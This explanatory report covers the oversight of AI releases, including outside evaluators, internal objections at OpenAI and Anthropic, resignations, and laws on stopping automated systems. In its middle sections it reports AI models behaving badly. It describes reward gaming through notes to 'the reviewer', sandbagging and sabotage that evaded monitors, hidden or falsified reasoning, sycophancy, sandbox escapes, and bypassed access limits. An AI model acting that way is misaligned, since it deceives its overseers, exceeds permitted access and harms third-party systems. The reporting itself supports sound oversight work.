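The access is useful, but it is far less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

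OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The evaluators also face restrictions on what they can publish. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If a researcher tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

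Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the four organizations good choices, but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge. That seems right, given the time limits and the restrictions on conversations. The pilot could still lead to something closer to the pledge, and the right to explain refusals gives the public a way to tell if it doesn't.

Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who get a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve them (Anthropic, 2026). But a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time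 as the board and the Trust, so the executives have usually approved it by then.

### A supervisor who could say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that evaluators of this kind can look and warn but can't stop anything. Amodei had compared his plan to bank supervision, but they reply that bank supervisors have three things his plan lacks. The bank can't stop paying supervisors when they disagree, supervisors have a known series of steps for escalating a concern, and after those steps they can order the bank to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that without these, an evaluator is an auditor who reports after the training run is over.

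The last part of the objection is too strong for OpenAI's pilot, which began after their paper appeared. Apollo Research can examine versions of a model saved during training, so it might find a problem while OpenAI can still fix it. But Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports the rest of the objection. It warns that these evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

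Warnings can still have an effect outside the company. NPR reports that in November, an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. Outside pressure is a slower and less certain way to hold back a model than refusing to approve it.

The paper proposes replacing the evaluator with a supervisor, an independent team inside each company that could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. The companies would all pay into a fund run by an independent body, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. The person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive, so the chief executive could not dismiss that person.

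Suppose that two weeks before a planned release, the supervisor's team finds that the company's monitoring misses the model's attempts to hide its actions. The team would first take this to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to the independent body, with a deadline at each step. If the company still wanted to go ahead and the model was above the published capability level, the supervisor could halt the release. Anyone who overrode the halt would have to report it.

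Rosenbacke and colleagues don't expect companies to accept all of this at once. They ask each company to start by publishing a map of who holds these powers and who can override them. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop, and a law could make the arrangement last. They also identify ways it could fail. A company might write the list of actions so narrowly that it never applies, or keep control over who joins the team. The supervisor would also depend on the company for information, much as OpenAI's board committee does. A supervisor could also be wrong, and a mistaken halt might delay a safe and useful model or a safety improvement it contains.

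### Why executives keep the decision

Anthropic's main argument against unconditional commitments, set out in its policy, is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what others did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

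The argument has some merit, because if one company holds back a model, the risk may only move to another. But it concerns what the decision should be rather than who should make it, and the board could weigh the competition as well as the chief executive can.

A second reason is that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a plan for its board to approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed so often. This is a sensible reason to let technical staff choose the tests, but a weaker one for leaving the final decision with executives, since directors can refuse a release without designing the tests themselves.

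Both companies cite a lack of experience with outside review. Anthropic describes external review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, with no well-established organizations or procedures for it. Others in the industry see the evaluator's role as similar to a financial auditor's and think the companies should focus on getting the engineering right. These are reasonable grounds for not giving an outside team the power to stop a model after six weeks at the company.

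But they don't apply to a company's own board, and Anthropic evidently trusts its board and Trust to make a difficult decision. It requires their approval when the risk across the industry is high and competition is a large part of the case for going ahead, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. If they can judge a release under those conditions, they could presumably approve ordinary releases too.

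## When have objections inside AI companies changed a release?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, then withdrew it within days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed, restricted or held back several models before any public launch. In explaining those decisions, the companies mostly described test results and security incidents, and rarely mentioned a person who objected. Staff at these companies seem to affect releases mainly when they can point to a measurement or incident that the company has already agreed to treat as serious.

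### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

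During training, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. It also weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The update included other changes, such as better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a person. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

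Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behavior, and the results were generally good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether a malicious person could use the model to do harm. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in what it informally called "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The testers who noticed something odd may not have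 talked to the researchers who could have identified it as sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call". The company writes "we" throughout, so readers can't tell from its account who made the decision or whether any tester argued against it.

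Whether the decision-makers deserve blame depends partly on how often the testers had raised concerns before, which OpenAI doesn't say. If the testers had felt uneasy about every earlier update and most had turned out fine, ignoring them again was understandable. If they had seldom complained, the decision-makers should have taken their unease very seriously.

### A rollback in five days

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, finished it on Friday, and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday, problems with the model's behavior were clear. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

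Michigan's unemployment agency took 16 months to switch off its automatic fraud findings. OpenAI could withdraw its new model much more easily because it still had the old one, could see users' reactions almost immediately, and had no budget that depended on the new model. But even a few days mattered at this scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

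In that first account, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers. Readers learned about them only from the longer account on May 2. If OpenAI had published only the first account, it would have seemed that nobody had noticed the fault in time.

OpenAI then changed its approval rules so that problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, would count as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI also promised to block launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

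The new rule directly addresses what happened in April 2025, when the people who approved the GPT-4o launch wrongly gave good numbers more weight than testers' unease. It doesn't give testers a veto, because whoever approves a launch still decides whether a tester's impression is serious enough to block it.

### Earlier conflicts at OpenAI

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that included an early version of GPT-4, without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Such releases needed the board's approval, but Microsoft controlled Bing and could start the test without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Roose (2024) for the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. Microsoft first denied that it had used OpenAI's model, then confirmed it and said the board had given its approval afterwards.

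In May 2024, a launch date left OpenAI's safety team too little time to perform its formal role. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that members of the team felt pushed to rush the tests of the original GPT-4o, which they squeezed into about a week. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

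On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The dismissal did not concern a release. The board had full legal authority to remove him, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats on the board.

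The directors may have erred by giving almost no explanation, which left staff and investors with little reason to support them. Whatever the cause, their authority lasted only as long as others accepted it, and a director who considers blocking a major release today knows what happened to them.

### Why ethical concerns lose to launch dates

Studies of technology workers suggest that the GPT-4o testers' experience is common. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people responsible for bringing ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers faced three main obstacles, the first of which was getting attention in organizations that revolve around product launches. Their concerns were also hard to quantify, while their companies rewarded people for improving metrics. Finally, frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships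 they needed to get anything done.

The second obstacle closely matches what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI had figures in favor of the update and only a feeling against it. Because of all three obstacles, the workers took a personal risk whenever they raised a concern, and the risk was greatest for people from marginalized groups. Their job was to raise concerns, but they lacked independence, one of the four conditions for a working stop power.

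*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) looked at software engineers more broadly. The researchers surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, on five continents and in many kinds of organization. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often couldn't resolve them. Some feared losing their income or a visa that depended on their job, and others worked for organizations that had no incentive to address their concerns. The study recommends helping engineers build collective power, because teaching them to spot ethical problems does little for those who have already spotted one and can't act on it.

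Neither study is a reliable basis for estimating how often objections succeed. People with an unresolved grievance may be more willing to talk to a researcher, and an engineer who got a feature changed with one email might not remember it as an ethical concern. The samples also predate the events of 2026 and include few people who build the most advanced models. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government that found significant worries about safety among staff at the companies building those models.

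### Which models did the companies hold back in 2026?

At least four models had a restricted, delayed or cancelled release in 2026, or never had one:

| Model | What the company did | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defense | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers |
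| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Used it heavily inside the company, with no plans to release it | Anthropic calls it one of many exploratory versions |
| Unnamed model (OpenAI) | Deactivated it | Presumably its part in the break-in at Hugging Face |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Delayed parts of its development and release, then launched it with extra safeguards | Tests and expert assessments of its hacking ability |

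Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company withholding a model that its own rules would apparently have let it sell. Early in training, staff saw signs that the model would be very capable. Before making it widely available inside the company, they spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage internal systems, Anthropic's first such check. It passed, and employees began using it on February 24. Their tests then showed how good it was at hacking. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a major model, Anthropic rated catastrophic risks as low and said its decision against general release did not stem from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

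So the formal process found no reason to stop, and the company held the model back anyway. This shows that executives can be more careful than their rules require. It also means that they could have decided the other way without breaking any rule, because the restriction depended on their judgment. The limit on this kind of capability didn't last long in any case. Anthropic later gave Mythos 5 to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5, a version with extra precautions, to the public, according to *Behold Mythos!*

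Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is weaker evidence of restraint, because there may have been no planned release for anyone to object to. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but Anthropic said it routinely trains versions it never intends to release. The company was also less sure of its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models.

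An unnamed OpenAI model had a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI staff saw early signs of the incident in May 2026 but recognized its significance only in July.

### How test results delayed Astra

Astra's delay is the best documented case. In early August, OpenAI's evaluators found large advances in the model's coding and hacking skills. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

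OpenAI had written down in advance what a Critical model would be able to do, such as break into many well-protected systems without human help. Uncertainty had been a reason to launch GPT-4o, but OpenAI treated uncertainty about whether Astra had reached the Critical level as a reason to act, so the evaluators didn't have to prove that Astra was dangerous.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. In one assessment, the model had built a working attack on a well-protected browser. Opening a file was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer. The company concluded that its new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. It released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after its first announcement. OpenAI hasn't given the original launch date in these posts, so the length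 of the delay is unclear.

Not every worrying result had this effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI took the trend seriously but released the model because Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in its other tests. A reasonable person could accept that argument, but an employee who thought the difficulty of monitoring Astra should itself stop the launch had no threshold to cite.

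The evaluators' findings clearly changed Astra's schedule, but it is unknown whether anyone had to overcome opposition to make that change. None of the posts about Astra identifies the official who approved the delay or the release, or mentions whether the company's safety advisers disagreed.

### Pauses in training

Some of the strongest interventions of 2026 came during training, long before a release. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when no one had mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Both habits suggested that the model was learning to please whoever graded it, much as GPT-4o had learned to please its users. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training, fixed the tasks that had taught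 these habits, and resumed from an earlier version.

Losing three days of training is expensive, but withdrawing a finished product costs far more. The staff could act early because they had spent more than a year building tools to watch for this behavior.

By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks for its models faster than anybody could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and let each one back only after it was repaired. Even so, Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left faulty tasks in place. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

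Also in April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. They could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria. By the company's account, the technical staff who interrupted these projects acted on their own initiative. The account leaves out who authorized them and what would have happened if a product manager had refused.

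After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that uses rewards. The company put its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for when a monitoring system raises its most urgent alarm, such as a report that an AI agent seems to be breaking into a protected server. The safety, security and research teams all receive an alert, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't need to persuade an executive first or be certain that the alarm is real.

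OpenAI's rule for pausing work is close to an internal veto for one kind of emergency. But OpenAI doesn't say who may restart the work, so a project manager might be able to undo the pause the next morning. Because the rule concerns violations of critical security boundaries, it would not have helped a tester who found GPT-4o's tone strange.

### Anthropic's limits on its own tests

Anthropic also stopped or restricted its own evaluations on two occasions. On July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching roughly 141,000 records of its own tests for similar behavior. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that same day, once staff had found cases where Claude might have reached the internet. Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, months before Anthropic discovered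 it.

It then restarted the internal tests with new protections, including software that blocks escape attempts before they run. In October, Anthropic reported more problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past its own browsing limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the July incidents and found that they had minimal impact.

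*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a broad response to minor harm, but a fairly easy one to make, because tests are easier to restrict than a product with paying customers, and Claude remained on sale. The restriction has a drawback for safety, because a model that behaves well without the internet may behave differently with it, and evaluators now have fewer chances to find out.

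### Employees who don't want the next models released

By late 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release models they had already built. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the monitors.

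The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted to use future models only inside the companies, or to stop training new ones. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared the executives would put profit first.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

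The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point about internal models. Outsiders would also lose most of their opportunities to study a model kept inside the company. But the reply doesn't address the employees' complaint about who decides, because "We may slow down" leaves the choice with the executives whose judgment they no longer trust.

The sources are anonymous, and the views of two dozen people don't establish what most staff at two large companies believe. The report doesn't identify a particular release that employees tried to block. The report is good evidence of a serious internal disagreement, but it is too recent to show whether the disagreement will change anything.

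### What did resigning achieve?

Employees who can't stop a model's release can resign and say why. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher quit over ethical concerns in February 2026, and that an Anthropic researcher announced the same week that he was leaving, partly to write poetry.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attracted far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after four months. In a post on X with more than 115 million views, he wrote that AI developers sincerely believed the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that he gave up his shares by leaving, because employees had to stay for six months before they owned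 any. That made him more credible, because he no longer gained from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology was, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Many of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study could not have afforded to resign as he did.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and stayed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. According to Fortune (2026), Marks, another insider, said that senior employees were the most worried and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

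Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing the industry down, and he and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic was probably going to publish something like the essay anyway, though the resignation may have affected its timing or tone. On August 31, a week before Coxon resigned, the company had already called for the industry to coordinate its pace and promised to say more in the coming weeks. By then, some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a public letter on the subject. The resignation did not lead to any announced change in a particular release.

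Departures can also weaken a company's safety work. By August OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams and its Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) doesn't give their reasons, so these may not have been protests. Either way, these experienced people were no longer there to read the next set of test results.

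Fear of resignations may influence AI companies' decisions more than actual resignations do. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work. He is an outsider, and OpenAI gives other reasons for the pause. But fear of losing researchers is a plausible motive, because the companies compete for a small number of them and can't easily replace a whole team.

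The employees' collective threat in the 2023 letter overturned a formal decision of OpenAI's board within days, which no individual resignation has come close to doing. They used that power to bring back their chief executive, and many of them stood to profit from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Getting 700 people to threaten to quit over a risky model would be much harder if releasing it made their shares more valuable, but a person with a veto could block the release without their support.

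## Which laws and official rules give insiders the power to stop a system?

Most official rules about stopping an automated system put the duty on an organization and let it decide who will act. When a rule does single out a person, that person usually gives advice or corrects one case at a time. Canada has the clearest release gate, because very senior officials there must approve the riskiest federal systems before anyone uses them. None of the rules below gives an engineer or analyst an internal veto:

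| Rule | Kind of power | Who holds it | What weakens it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Duty to discontinue AI that lacks required safeguards | The agency | Its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards | In force |
| EU data protection law | Advice | Data protection officer | The organization may ignore it | In force |
| EU AI Act | Override, and a duty to suspend dangerous systems | Assigned staff, and the organization | The organization decides who may do what | High-risk rules start in December 2027 |
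| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Release gate | A department's top official, or the Treasury Board | The department rates its own system | In force |
| Kate Chaney's bill in Australia | Override of high-risk decisions | Officials | Needs votes in a house the government controls | A bill |
| California's SB 53 | Protected warnings | Staff who handle catastrophic risks | The company may go ahead anyway | In force |
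| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Published safety rules, plus audits in Illinois | AI companies | The companies write the rules | Start on January 1, 2027 |
| White House Accord | Safety teams, auditors and board reviews | Six AI companies | Voluntary | First deadline on December 31 |

### The chief AI officer in US agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires every US federal agency to have a chief AI officer. Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the executive branch, and officials call his memorandum M-25-21. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) still directed agencies to M-25-21 in August 2026.

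The chief AI officer is the agency head's "senior advisor on AI" and must both promote the use of AI and oversee its risks. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The agency head picks the officer, and the memorandum contains no protection against dismissal.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. Detecting benefit fraud is one of the listed examples. The agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it and offer people an appeal. A reviewer from inside the agency who didn't help develop the system gives advisory comments on the assessment. The system can't be used until another official signs to accept the risk, but OMB encourages agencies to give that job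 to someone accountable for the program's results. In the Robodebt case, this could have been Mark Withnell, the manager whose branch had proposed the scheme.

If a high-impact use lacks any of the required practices, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The memorandum doesn't name the person who has to do this, but the chief AI officer can trigger it indirectly. Suppose a benefits office has classified its fraud model as low-risk and skipped the impact assessment. The officer can reclassify the model as high-impact at any time, and the agency must then stop using it unless the officer waives the assessment. This power is fairly close to a veto, but it applies only when required safeguards are missing. Agencies must also stop using AI whose risks they can't properly reduce, but the memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether the risks can be reduced enough.

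The officer's power to let a system continue is much clearer. They can waive a required practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They can't delegate this power. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small pilots are exempt from the practices if the officer certifies them.

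The memorandum doesn't cover systems that follow only rules written by people, so an American agency could run something like Robodebt's averaging, or the logic trees in Michigan's MiDAS, without triggering any of these duties.

### What agencies did when the deadline came

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them about the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short but did not say how many. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said it had removed non-compliant uses, but its one remaining high-impact system still had no completed independent review.

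So the duty probably did stop some systems. The public accounts don't show who made those decisions, or whether anyone at the agencies had wanted to stop the systems earlier.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removes the safeguards without a waiver. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since software for managing records seldom decides anyone's benefits. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). However, OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

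FedScoop found very few waivers. One waiver, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, exempted a document search tool from independent review, even though the Department of Energy had not classified the tool as high-impact. Homeland Security and the Justice Department had posted no update.

Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. Its September 2026 directive lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including prohibitions such as the one on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a prohibition the officer can turn off isn't a real rule. He also objected that the waivers never expire and that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review them. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law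 and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duties should still apply when the officer waives OMB's minimum practices, but not necessarily when the officer waives the department's own prohibitions. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Even a clear right to intervene requires staff to exercise it. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staffing cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event disagreed. OMB requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which leaves each agency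 to decide how many people that takes.

### Europe's protected advisers and future stop buttons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities and many companies to appoint a data protection officer. The employer can't instruct the officer on how to do the job or punish them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. Few of the insiders in the cases above had comparable independence. But the officer's task under Article 39 is "to inform and advise" and to monitor compliance. An organization planning risky data processing must seek the officer's advice on its impact assessment, but may reject that advice. European data protection authorities recommend in their guidance that the organization record its reasons for doing so.

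It might be hard to give a data protection officer a veto. In a 2023 case involving the company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the officer can't also have tasks that involve deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. An officer who had to approve every system would come close to making those decisions, although refusing a system isn't quite the same as designing it.

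The EU's AI Act creates stronger powers over "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the organization has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

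An employer could choose to make the stop button an internal veto, because the Act lets organizations arrange their own staff and doesn't specify who may switch a system back on. A city like Amsterdam could let caseworkers dismiss individual fraud flags while only an alderman could suspend the model. The duty to suspend is harder to avoid than the American one in one respect, because an organization that suspends a system must tell an outside authority about the danger, though an official can still decide that there is no danger to report.

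These provisions were supposed to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as welfare, employment and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so no European welfare agency has to provide the button yet. Like the American memorandum, the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

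### Canada's approval levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology, explicitly including rules-based systems, that assists or replaces the judgment of federal officials who make decisions about people. Before launching a system, the department fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high and irreversible impact (Level IV).

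Level I and II systems need no special approval to operate. A Level III system needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior public servant, and a Level IV system needs it from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. At both Levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision in each case. Experts from outside the department's team review systems at Level II and above, but they only advise.

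A department can affect its system's level through its answers to the questionnaire, which produce a score. Level III starts just above 50 percent of the maximum. If the department reports enough measures to reduce the risk, it gets a 15 percent deduction. A system with a score of 55 percent would then fall to Level II, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve it. The deduction sensibly rewards departments for adding safeguards, but the officials who want the system also describe those safeguards. They must publish the results, so an outsider can dispute them.

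The Canadian process might have stopped Robodebt, because it would have shown a description of averaging to the people approving the scheme and to an outside expert, and the Australian proposal depended on hiding that method. But much the same people would have made the decision. The Australian equivalent of a deputy head was Kathryn Campbell, whose department had proposed the scheme, and in any case a committee of ministers approved it.

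### What Australia did after Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation in general, both limited to what the government "should consider". Recommendation 17.1 is for a consistent legal framework, with a clear way for people to seek review and with algorithms open to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 is for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither would let someone inside an agency stop a system.

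The government accepted both recommendations, but in September 2026 the independent member Kate Chaney told parliament that it still hadn't implemented them, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The Attorney-General is now leading work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that are allowed to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

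Officials have made some progress in how they draft new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which isn't binding policy, explains that a computer needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law must nominate a human with "ultimate responsibility" for it. This person is usually a minister or the head of the agency, identified by position, and the law treats the computer's decision as theirs. This makes it clear who is accountable, but a minister treated as having made 100,000 decisions won't have looked at most of them.

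### An aged care tool that assessors can't overrule

Since November 2025, an algorithm in Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has decided how much government-funded help older people get at home, with less room for human judgment than in many earlier Australian systems. An assessor visits the person and enters the information. The tool then applies fixed rules to place the person at a funding level, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report from the Australian National Audit Office. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse ended up at a lower level, and the assessors couldn't change the result.

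According to internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), an official called a delegate sets the funding level but must follow the "criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". In practice, this means accepting the algorithm's classification. The law prevents an assessor who disagrees from overriding it, whereas Allegheny County's supervisors can reject a score if they give reasons.

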